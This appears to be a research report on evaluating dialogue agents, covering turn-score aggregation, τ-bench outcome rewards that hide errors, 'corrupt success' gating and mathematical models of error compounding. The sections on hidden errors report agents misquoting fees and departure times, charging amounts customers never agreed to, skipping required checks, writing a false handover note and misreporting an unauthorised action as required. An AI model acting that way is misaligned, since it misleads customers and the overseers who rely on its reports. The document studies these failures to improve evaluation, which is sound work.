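*Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (Komma, Chandrasekarasastry and colleagues, 2023) tested rules for combining turn scores against human judgments of whole conversations. In its Dialog Quality Annotation study, expert annotators at Amazon scored every turn of 3,569 Alexa conversations and then rated each conversation as a whole. Conversations rated 3 or less out of 5 counted as defective.

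An existing model estimated the probability that each turn was defective. Komma and colleagues combined these estimates using four simple rules, and trained a new model on dialogue-level labels for 2,855 conversations. They tested the rules and the new model on the remaining 714 conversations and on 105 from a shopping service that the new model hadn't seen in training. The table gives F1, which is high only when a method finds most of the defective conversations and raises few false alarms.

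| Method | F1, familiar services | F1, shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Later turns weighted more | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Last turn | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Defective if either the mean or the last turn is | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Model trained on dialogue labels | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The last turn's score alone worked better than the mean of all turn scores on familiar services, where conversations averaged 2.6 turns. It did badly on shopping conversations, which averaged 4.8 turns, and identified only 23% of the defective ones.

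The trained model had an advantage because it could learn the annotators' cut-off from examples, while the rules used a fixed cut-off of 0.5. That can't fully explain its better results, because the model also beat the best rule on a measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off, by 0.79 to 0.76 for conversations of up to three turns and by 0.84 to 0.69 for those of seven or more. Only 30 conversations were that long, so the size of the second gap is uncertain.

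Komma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to "fatal turns", single failures that spoil an otherwise good conversation. In their invented example, a customer asks about a delivery, and the three turns have defect probabilities of 0.05, 0.75 and 0.01. The mean is 0.27 and the last turn scores 0.01, so a conversation judged by either number would pass. The minimum rule, which scores a conversation by its worst turn, would have used the 0.75 and caught the failure, but the study didn't test it. The study therefore shows that dialogue labels beat averages and last-turn scores, but not whether they beat the minimum rule.

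The labels also measure satisfaction rather than correctness. Annotators' ratings of whole conversations correlated at 0.86 with their judgment of whether users had completed their goals, but an annotator who can't see how much the company owes would probably give conversation B full marks.

### Open-ended chat

In open-ended chat there is often no goal to complete, and the best way to collect ratings depends on how the systems differ. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared BlenderBot 3B, a Facebook chatbot, with three related models, using five rating methods and conversations with six bot replies each. The table shows how often BlenderBot 3B won. Crowdworkers judged which bot they would prefer to talk to, except in the last two rows, where they rated each bot separately.

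| Method | Against a version free to give short replies (%) | Against a much smaller version (%) | Against a version without dialogue training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at every turn | 74 | 49 | 93 |
| Choose between two conversations with people | 77 | 56 | 70 |
| Choose between two conversations that bots held with themselves | 82 | 55 | 66 |
| Mark each reply of one bot | 55 | 59 | 64 |
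| Score one bot at the end | 58 | 60 | 71 |

Workers who chose between replies at every turn were best at identifying the bot without dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense in context. Workers who compared whole conversations were slightly better at noticing a difference in reply length. A high percentage favoring BlenderBot 3B shows that a method is sensitive only if BlenderBot 3B really is the better bot, as Smith and colleagues expected.

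The aggregation rule also affects these figures. The top row gives each conversation to the bot that won more of its turns. If every turn counts separately, 93% becomes 82% and 74% becomes 67%, while 49% becomes 52%. The workers' choices are identical in both calculations. (Smith and colleagues also left out the opening turns, which separated the bots less well, so the turn-level figures are flattering.)

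Workers' marks for later replies predicted their final score better than their marks for earlier replies did. Smith and colleagues suggest a recency bias, which would fit the extra weight of the final turn in the film study. They also cite psychological research in which first impressions carry extra weight, so the last-turn rule is at best a rough model of how people judge a dialogue.

### Model judges at both levels

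Some studies from 2025 and 2026 make similar comparisons with model judges. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each chatbot reply after seeing only the user message before it. The average of these scores closely tracked the scores for full conversations. This supports using the mean, but if a chatbot behaves much the same throughout a conversation, almost any rule for combining turn scores would give this result, because the mean, minimum and last-turn scores would be nearly equal.

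*Enjoy Your Talk*, a benchmark from July 2026, gives a reason to distrust the last-turn rule when the judge is a model. It reports that its judge exaggerated a "warm-up effect" over the conversation, and advises against reporting unweighted scores from late turns alone. The comparison with human scores was a small pilot with five annotators, who could see the judge's scores while giving their own.

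A rule for combining turn scores cannot correct scores that are wrong. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, compared model judges with the ratings that 90 users gave to 6,474 turns of their own conversations. Judges given no information about the individual user correlated with those ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21. A judge that also received a summary of the user's past ratings reached 0.36.

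Judging the whole conversation at once isn't a reliable alternative, at least with small models. In *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen 2.5 7B and two small DeepSeek models on open-ended conversations and found only modest correlations between the models' scores and human scores. Those models are far weaker than the best available in late 2026, so the result may not apply to current judges.

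### Which level to label

The best argument for dialogue-level labels is that goals, recovery and effort are visible only over a whole conversation. In another invented example from Komma and colleagues, a user asks for the Giants' score and hears about the New York football team. The user explains that they meant the San Francisco baseball team, and the assistant gives that team's result. The first turn failed, but Komma and colleagues consider this a high-quality conversation. Similarly, when a user has to rephrase a request three times, the problem is the repetition.

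Evaluators can recover some of this from a record of the turns, for example by counting repairs, as PARADISE did. A dialogue-level score can also let good qualities make up for a serious error. *ToolTurns* (2026) uses a model judge to rate each conversation on five aspects and gives correctness a weight of 0.30. A conversation with a completely wrong final answer and full marks on everything else would score 0.70. *ToolTurns* also reports task success separately so that such failures stay visible.

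Turn-level labels show a developer which reply to fix, and they keep a severe error visible. Wang and colleagues argue that whole-conversation outcomes dilute the few turns that matter most to a user. But people can find it hard to label individual turns consistently. In *DistressBench*, clinicians' agreement on final-turn criteria was 0.64, but their agreement on turn-by-turn labels for the same conversations was about 0.03, barely above chance, and the researchers withdrew their turn-by-turn analysis. This is a serious problem for judgments about emotional support, but less so for refunds, which a program can compare with the amount owed.

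For task-oriented systems, it is sensible to keep both turn-level and dialogue-level labels and not let high scores on other turns offset a severe error. TD-EVAL, for instance, ranks systems separately by turn scores and by comparisons of whole conversations. Studying error accumulation also requires keeping the turn scores in their original order, because all five rules in the refund example give conversation B the same score whether the refund goes wrong in turn 2 or turn 9.

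## Errors that a correct final result hides

An outcome score needs no rule for combining turn scores, and a program can calculate it cheaply and get the same answer every time. But it misses errors made during a conversation that still reaches the correct final result. Studies from 2026 that measured the share of conversations with such errors report figures from 8% to 83%, depending mainly on what they count as an error.

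### What τ-bench rewards

In one of τ-bench's retail tasks, the simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. Yao and colleagues wrote the task so that the store's policy allows only one correct result. The reward is 1 if the agent's only change to the database is to return the bottle, with the refund going to the right credit card (r_action), and if the characters "54.04" and "41.64" appear in its messages (r_output). What the agent looks up, in what order, and what else it says don't affect the reward.

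A customer-service agent should also succeed consistently, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that k separate runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. To estimate it for one task, an evaluator runs the task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all of them:

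pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

An agent that succeeds in three runs out of four gets 3/4 for pass^1, 3/6 for pass^2 and 0 for pass^4. In 2024 GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of retail runs, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so some tasks must have been reliably easy for GPT-4o. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, rather than all k. Both measures count only rewards, so an agent that quotes the wrong fee in every run can still have a perfect pass^k.

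The successors to τ-bench changed what a task can check. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, gave the simulated customer tools too. In their new telecom tasks, for example, the agent may have to talk the customer through turning off airplane mode. A task's author can choose among τ-bench's two checks and three new ones:

- whether the final state meets some condition, such as the phone having service
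- whether the expected tool calls occurred
- whether a plain-language statement about the conversation is true, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue"

The last two could catch some hidden errors, but only in tasks whose reward includes them. Success in the telecom tasks depends only on the final state. τ³-bench (2026) added banking tasks and voice conversations and fixed more than 75 existing tasks, according to *tau bench explained*, a blog post by Future AGI, which sells evaluation tools.

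### How errors escape the score

Acikgoz and colleagues show two conversations that received perfect scores despite a false statement in each. In the MultiWOZ example, the user asks for an expensive restaurant in the centre of Cambridge, then specifies Caribbean food. The database returns no matches, but the system says it has found NAME, an expensive Caribbean restaurant in the centre, and offers to book a table. The user then asks about European food, the database returns three restaurants, and the system reports them. The conversation scores 100% on both MultiWOZ measures, Inform and Success.

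The false offer goes undetected because later turns overwrite it, as Acikgoz and colleagues explain, and because the placeholder means that the system never has to name a restaurant that doesn't exist. A live customer would probably have accepted the table. This customer instead asks about European food, as if the system had found nothing, presumably because the message comes from a recording in which the clerk gave the correct answer.

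In the τ-bench example, a customer asks how many T-shirt options the store has, and the agent says 12 and lists some of them. According to the paper's caption, only 10 exist, but the model judge's comments mention 10 listed and two unavailable in one place, and 11 listed, including two unavailable, in another. The agent may have counted shirts that were out of stock. It still gets a reward of 1, because the string match finds "10" in front of the tenth shirt in its numbered list.

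Many errors go undetected because they leave no trace in the database. When the agent should refuse a request, the correct final database is the one it started with. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent that prints all the data passes 40% and 9.6%, so accidental string matches add little on tasks that require no change to the database. Such matches could matter more in tasks like the T-shirt one, where the customer also wanted to return three items. Some newer benchmarks avoid passing agents that do nothing. In *MultiVerse* (2026), such an agent passes none of the 397 tasks.

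Even when a task requires a change, the database doesn't record what the agent said about it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) gives several examples from τ-bench's airline tasks, all with a reward of 1. In one, Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model from late 2025, moved a customer to the correct flight, which left at 11 pm, but gave the departure time as 5 pm when it offered the flight, asked for confirmation and reported the change.

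In another example, Mistral-Large-3 told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69. The customer agreed, and the booking tool charged $209. Cao and colleagues write that the customer left believing the upgrade had cost $69, but in their transcript the agent reports the $209 right after charging it. The violation was charging an amount the customer had not agreed to.

An agent can also skip a required check and still reach the correct final result. Suppose an airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and a customer asks to cancel a flight they say they booked this morning. The agent cancels it without looking up the booking time. If the customer told the truth, the database ends up correct. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for such cases. It uses a short program for each rule about changing a booking, and each program looks up the facts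 its rule depends on. Whenever an agent changes a booking, the detector runs the program and searches the earlier conversation for a tool call that had already returned those facts. If there was none and the final database is still correct, the run is a near-miss.

Rabinovich and colleagues tested six models on corrected airline tasks from τ²-bench. Near-misses made up between 8% (Qwen2.5-72B) and 17% (GPT-5-chat) of the runs in which the agent changed the database. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, the rate was 14%. On about 400 runs that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, the detector found every near-miss and raised no false alarms. The rates depend on the setup, because the researchers themselves added the tool that agents most often failed to use, which reports a flight's status. However, the detector also accepted other lookups that gave the same information.

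Finally, an agent can misreport the conversation as it ends. In one transcript from Cao and colleagues, a customer on a delayed flight claims to be a Gold member and demands compensation. The agent, GPT-5, looks up the account and finds a "regular" membership, but then transfers the customer to a human representative with a note that begins "Gold member". The reward is 1 because the agent looked up the account and changed nothing, but a representative who trusted the note could pay compensation that the airline doesn't owe.

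Newer models also write false reports. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of whether agents follow long workplace rulebooks, describes a run in which GPT-5.5 processed an employee's departure without authorisation and then reported it as a required action. The example comes from an analysis of failures, so it shows misreporting but not an error that the score missed.

### Counting corrupt successes

Cao and colleagues at the travel-technology company Amadeus use the term "corrupt success" for a success that involves a violation. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, is based on four consistency checks. The table applies them to the invented airline conversation from the start of this report, in which the agent misquoted a fee and changed a booking without permission.

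| Check | What it compares | Result in the invented conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions with the policy | Fails: the agent changed the booking without a yes |
| Policy faithfulness | The agent's statements about the rules with the policy | Fails: it quoted a $75 fee instead of $50 |
| Execution consistency | What the agent says it did with its tool calls | Arguably fails: it said it was working on a change it had already made |
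| Data faithfulness | The facts in its messages with the results of its tool calls | Passes: the flight details were right |

A model judge gives each check a 1 or a 0 for the whole conversation. It also marks whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes (intent) and whether it answered every direct question. The gated score multiplies all six marks by the original reward:

gated score = reward × compliance × policy faithfulness × execution × data faithfulness × intent × questions

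The invented conversation goes from 1 to 0.

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks, with four runs per task. GPT-4.1 played the customer. GPT-5 also judged the runs, using the policy, the task's correct answer and the full transcript. The shares in the fourth column follow from the two success rates.

| Model and tasks | Success rate | Gated success rate | Successes with a violation | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
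|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Kimi, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Mistral, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Between 27% and 78% of successes contained a violation. The gate also reverses the ranking of two models on the retail tasks, where Mistral has a higher original success rate than Kimi but a lower gated one.

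When attempts with rule violations count as failures, the share of retail tasks that GPT-5 completes in all four attempts (pass^4) falls from 58% to 24%. The share it completes at least once in four attempts (gated pass@4) is 87%, so GPT-5 could usually follow the rules on a given task but didn't do so consistently.

These results depend on the judge, so Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline conversations it flagged as corrupt successes. They confirmed 94% of the flags for GPT-5 and Kimi and 95% for Mistral, which is good evidence that most of these conversations contain a real violation. The check doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed, which could make the true shares higher. Missed violations could also distort the comparison between models, because GPT-5 judged its own conversations as well as the other models'.

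The hand-checking wasn't perfect either. In two conversations on the same task, the agent tells a customer that it can't add travel insurance after booking. Cao and colleagues call this statement correct when the agent is GPT-5 but a false claim about policy when it is Mistral. The Mistral conversation had other violations, so it would count as corrupt even without this one.

### Which violations matter

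*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports an even higher share from testing a tool called AgentPex on τ²-bench conversations. AgentPex uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and predict which tool calls the task will need. Model judges then compare the conversation with the rules and the predicted plan. AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of the 58 conversations (83%) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, earned the full reward.

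In at least 46 of the 48 flagged successes, Claude broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. It broke this rule 449 times, in 128 of its 140 conversations. Only 12 conversations were free of the error, so at least 46 of the 58 successful ones must have included it. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many of the 48 also contained a more serious violation.

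According to a prompt in *MemComposer* (2026) for auditing successful customer-service conversations, the customer never sees text sent together with a tool call. Breaking the rule against sending the two together is harmless if the text was "One moment, please", but serious if it listed the details of a change for the customer to approve, because the customer never got to read them.

Some of the other violations are minor. In one conversation, Claude correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings. AgentPex flagged Claude's remark that the itinerary "now makes more sense" because it broke a rule against subjective comments. It also flagged that Claude hadn't looked up the bookings again afterwards, a step that came from the predicted plan. In 11 instances, Claude did arithmetic itself instead of calling the calculator, as in the correct sum "$248 + $259 = $507".

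OpenAI's o4-mini, released in 2025, never combined text with a tool call, but in seven instances it changed an account without verifying the customer's identity. The two models' average rewards were close, at 41% for Claude and 39% for o4-mini. A company worried about fraud should care far more about those seven instances than about Claude's 449.

The gated score has the same weakness, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, because every violation is equally disqualifying. One of Kimi's conversations got a 0 for policy faithfulness because the agent said customers can't modify basic economy tickets and left out an exception for cabin upgrades. That error counts as much as charging a customer $209 after they agreed to $69. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future.

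One way to set such weights is to ask what would have to change for the violation to do harm. Kimi gave one customer a departure time of 5 pm, which already does harm because the customer faces a six-hour wait at the airport. A skipped eligibility check does harm only when the customer is mistaken or lying. In an example from Rabinovich and colleagues, a patient booking a clinic appointment mentions being a Gold member, which affects the price. Nearly every agent they tried accepted this without checking. The outcome is correct for real Gold members, but anyone else could get the discount by claiming to be one. A sum done without the calculator does harm only if it is wrong, which an evaluator can check.

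*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave once people use it. This is a reply to evaluators who would still count a success by an unexpected route as a success, because outcomes are what matter in the real world. The need to predict behavior is a good reason to count skipped checks, since some of a company's customers will lie, but a much weaker reason to count remarks about itineraries.

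Outcome scores reflect many of the mistakes that agents make when they change the database. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each additional deviation in a step that changes the database cuts the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. If an agent's odds were 3 to 1, a 75% chance of success, a 92% cut would reduce that chance to about 19%. The errors left in successful conversations are therefore more likely to be false statements, skipped checks and missing confirmations. In the hand-checked airline conversations, false statements about policy or data made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 55% of Mistral's and 65% of Kimi's.

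An outcome score can also hide how serious a failure was. Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses for an exception to policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give the customer an improper credit, refund or upgrade. That error would normally make the final database wrong and fail the run, but it would count no more than wrongly refusing to help.

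Evidence on newer models is thinner. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (October 2026) reports at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 τ³-bench runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and in 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both models are small, and because the counts include failed runs, they don't show how often a successful run contains a violation. Larger models now get high outcome scores. *Think Before You Act* (October 2026) reports a pass^3 of 74.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, but that figure doesn't show how many of the successes were free of violations.

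### When the test is wrong

An agent can also get a failing outcome score when it did nothing wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Nine had an expected answer that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous customer instructions, and eight had an error in the database or the grading. On its *Benchmark* page, Princeton HAL counts 24 of the 50 tasks as having known problems.

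Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the average on the faulty tasks must have been about 1.6%. Part of this gap arises because the researchers began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed. But they also checked each task by hand, and an agent that follows the policy can't pass a task with an answer key that contradicts the policy.

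An agent can also pass a faulty test by accident, as GPT-5 did in another of Cao and colleagues' transcripts. A customer with a family emergency asks to cancel a basic economy ticket, then to change its date, then to add insurance. The policy forbids all three, and the agent refuses each time, though it also tries to transfer the customer to a human, which the customer had ruled out. It then offers a new booking for $186, which the policy allows, and asks for confirmation. The simulated customer says yes but includes the marker that ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent can't make the booking.

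The reward is 1 because the task's answer key is an unchanged database. If the simulator had waited one more turn and the agent had made the booking, the reward would have been 0. Yet the new booking was a legitimate alternative, and it would have satisfied both of the task's plain-language statements, that the agent should not cancel the original ticket and should not change it. The judge gave the agent a 0 for execution consistency because it never made the promised booking, but Cao and colleagues attribute that failure to the simulator. They say early endings also explain four of the 14 Mistral conversations with execution errors, so some of the violations they count aren't the agent's fault.

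Simulated customers make other mistakes. Barres and colleagues found that the simulator in τ-bench's retail tasks had an error rate of 40% and a critical error rate of 12%. In their telecom tasks, where the simulated phone limits what the customer can do and report, the rates were 16% and 6%.

When an outcome score and a check on the agent's conduct disagree, either one may be wrong. *Think Before You Act* adds checks that can stop an agent before it acts. In trials, the check on transfers to human staff flagged 26% of the transfers in airline conversations that had otherwise succeeded, and the researchers turned it off for those tasks. Someone would have to read those conversations to tell which flags were right and which were false alarms, because the transcripts from Cao and colleagues show that a successful conversation can include a transfer with a false note or about the wrong booking.

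*CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated workplace, sets conditions that a check must meet before a failure counts against the agent. The agent must have been able to know what was expected and to do it, and the situation being checked must have come up in that run. The check must fail the behaviour it names and pass acceptable behaviour, and the records must be sufficient to show whether the agent passed. To test the checks, the researchers wrote about seven deliberately wrong solutions per task, and 92.8% of the checks failed at least one of them. After each run, their software verifies that the scripted events happened as written and voids the run if they didn't. A run gets no score if the model judge can't decide on one of the checks.

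## Ways in which errors can accumulate

A long conversation may contain more errors than a short one because it has more turns, because its later turns are harder, because one error leads to another, or because a single wrong entry spoils every answer that depends on it. Each explanation has a simple mathematical model, and the models make different predictions about long conversations.

### A constant chance of error

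Suppose each turn is correct with the same probability p, whatever happened earlier. The chance that t turns are all correct is p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the length at which the success rate falls to s:

length = ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the 50% length, the number of turns after which the system has an even chance of having made a mistake, from about 69 to about 693. A test of single turns would show the same change as an improvement of less than one percentage point.

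The formula assumes that p stays constant, that errors are independent and that the system never corrects itself, so any error makes the task fail. Customer-service conversations often break the last assumption. The invented airline conversation contained two errors and still got an outcome score of 1. In such cases, p^t is the share of conversations with no errors, which can be much lower than the share with a correct outcome.

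Nothing deteriorates in this model, so turn 60 is as reliable as turn 1.

In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, however, accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model that they told to answer without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, and a rate that high would have been noticeable on the first turn. Sinha and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy partly to the models having their own earlier mistakes in their input.

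### An error rate that changes from turn to turn

Let h_t be the chance that the first error comes at turn t, among conversations with no error so far. Statisticians call this the hazard. The share of conversations still free of errors after t turns is

S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_t)

and a plot of S(t) against t is a survival curve. If the hazard rises by one point per turn, from 1% at turn 1 to 10% at turn 10, then 57% of conversations finish ten turns without an error. If it falls from 10% to 1%, the answer is also 57%, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. After five turns the figures are 86% and 66%. An evaluator therefore needs the whole curve, and not just its last point, to tell whether the hazard rises or falls.

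Even the whole curve doesn't explain a rise, which may only mean that later turns are harder.

### One error makes the next more likely

The simplest model of error propagation has two conditional error rates, one for turns after a correct turn and one for turns after an incorrect one. Suppose these are 5% and 40%. A system that has just made an error then has a 60% chance of getting the next turn right, so it often recovers.

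In the long run, as many turns must switch from correct to wrong as from wrong to correct. If the overall error rate is π, then 0.05 × (1 − π) = 0.60 × π, which gives π = 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7%. The table compares ten-turn conversations under this model with ones in which errors are independent but equally common.

| | Independent errors | Propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per conversation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
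| Conversations with no errors | 45% | 58% |
| Average errors in conversations that have any | 1.40 | 1.84 |

Both columns contain the same number of errors, but propagation clusters them into fewer conversations, so more conversations are error-free. An evaluator who knew only the average error rate and used p^t would expect 45% of conversations to be error-free, and might take the higher observed share as a sign that errors don't spread.

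Developers, however, usually want to know what they would gain by stopping errors from causing further errors. The error rate would then be 5% whether or not the previous turn contained an error. If the first turn also has a 5% error rate, a ten-turn conversation has a 0.95^10 = 60% chance of containing no errors. That chance is the same with propagation, because propagation can't start until an error occurs. (The 58% in the table assumes that the first turn already has the long-run error rate.) But the average number of errors per conversation would fall from 0.73 to 0.50. A survival curve can't be used to detect this kind of propagation, because it follows each conversation only until its first error.

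The model also limits how far the error rate can rise. The rate goes from 5% on the first turn to 6.8% on the second and 7.4% on the third, and by the fifth it is close to its limit of 7.7%. If a system's error rate is still rising at turn 50, these two fixed rates can't be the reason.

### A wrong entry in a shared record

Some errors make later turns wrong because those turns depend on them. In the running-total task, the correct totals for the numbers 12, −5 and 30 are 12, 7 and 37. A model that answers 12, 17 and 47 has made one mistake, in the second turn. It adds 30 correctly in the third turn, but the total is still wrong, and every later total will be wrong until something corrects the error. Sinha and colleagues avoid counting the same mistake repeatedly by checking whether each turn updates the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

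A dialogue system can carry an error forward in a record, such as a booking, a note of what the user wants or an assumption in an earlier message. For example, a 1990 system wrongly found no flights from Atlanta to Denver, so it couldn't then find the cheapest one.

Suppose each turn has a 1% chance of corrupting the record and every answer depends on the record. The table gives the expected number of wrong turns for dialogues of different lengths.

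| Turns | Each error affects only its own turn | Each later turn has a 25% chance of repairing the record | No repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 1.97 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 1.43 | 7.23 |

Without repair, doubling a conversation's length nearly quadruples the number of wrong turns, at least while most conversations are still uncorrupted. With repair, the number slightly more than doubles. The share of conversations with no errors falls from 90% to 82% to 67% as length increases, and is the same in all three columns.

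In real conversations, only some turns use the corrupted entry, so correct turns can separate the errors it causes. An agent might misquote a fee in turn 2, handle turns 3 and 4 correctly, and repeat the wrong fee in turn 5. An evaluator who looks only at the preceding turn would record turn 5 as an error after a correct turn, even though the cause was in turn 2. A correct turn after a wrong one also doesn't mean that the system has fixed the earlier error. For example, an agent might overcharge a customer and then correctly answer a question about baggage without refunding the difference.

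### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

The best-known theoretical result on how errors accumulate comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that the usual theory assumes the program meets similar situations in training and in use. However, the program's own actions affect which situations it meets. For example, if it learns to steer a car from recordings of a human driver who never drifts towards the verge, it has no examples of how to steer back.

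Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, and the task has T steps.

1. The chance that the learner first goes wrong at step t is at most ε.
2. After that it may be in a situation that the expert never met. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong.
3. A first mistake at step t therefore costs at most T − t + 1 steps. Adding this up over all the steps gives at most ε × T(T + 1)/2, which is on the order of T²ε.

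With ε = 0.01 and T = 20, the learner could get 2.1 steps wrong on average, compared with 0.2 if mistakes did not affect later steps. The 2.1 figure is close to the 1.97 in the table because unrepaired corruption is nearly the worst case.

The expert's situations correspond to reference history, and the learner's correspond to own history. A 1% error rate on reference history is therefore compatible with anything from about 0.2 to about 2 wrong turns in a twenty-turn live conversation.

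Ross and Bagnell also showed that no better general guarantee exists for plain copying, according to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021). But this guarantee covers the worst case, and growth can be linear under more favourable conditions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to a learner's inability to return to the expert's path after leaving it. If a learner always recovers within k steps, each departure adds at most k wrong steps, and the total is at most about kTε. With k = 4, that is 0.8 wrong steps in twenty.

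Growth is also linear if the error rate ε holds in the situations the learner itself creates, because the expected number of mistakes is then Tε. Some training methods aim for this by asking the expert what to do during the learner's own attempts. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that many experimenters have found such methods helpful, but that the benefit may have little to do with the length of the task. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) credits Foster and colleagues with showing in 2024 that changing what the learner optimises can also remove the harmful dependence on length when the learner chooses among discrete actions.

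Errors can grow faster when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with length even when the system being controlled is stable. The quadratic result is more relevant to dialogue systems because they choose words and tool calls, which are discrete.

### LeCun's argument that language models are doomed

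Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the constant-error formula to argue that language models can never be reliable. The models he had in mind are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, presents the argument on one slide. Written out in full, it has four premises:

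1. Each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
2. This probability is the same for every token.
3. Errors are independent of one another.
4. An answer that has left the set of correct answers never gets back in.

An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1%, an answer of 200 tokens has a 13% chance of being correct. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still calling autoregressive LLMs doomed in September 2025.

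The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises describe real systems. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) proposes comparing the formula with a two-state chain that allows recovery, to see which better predicts how success changes with length.

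One reply to the argument that errors compound is that most slips are harmless. This works against the version in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024), which assumes that the model must match a single correct answer token by token. It works less well against LeCun's version, where e is the probability that a token makes the answer wrong. Harmless synonyms don't count towards e, so the reply shows that e may be small but not that it is zero.

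Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, develop the reply by arguing that only a few "key" tokens matter, such as factual claims and logical connections. If an answer has k key tokens with error rate e_key, and n − k others with error rate e_non, then

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which about 9% of tokens depended on distant context. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 of these key tokens, with a 1% error rate on them and none on the rest, its chance of being correct is 40%, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate. But if 9% of tokens are key at every length, the chance of a correct answer still decays exponentially with length, only about eleven times more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues get a more gradual decline by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the answer, or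 stops growing. They call this a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens together with the error rates on key and other tokens.

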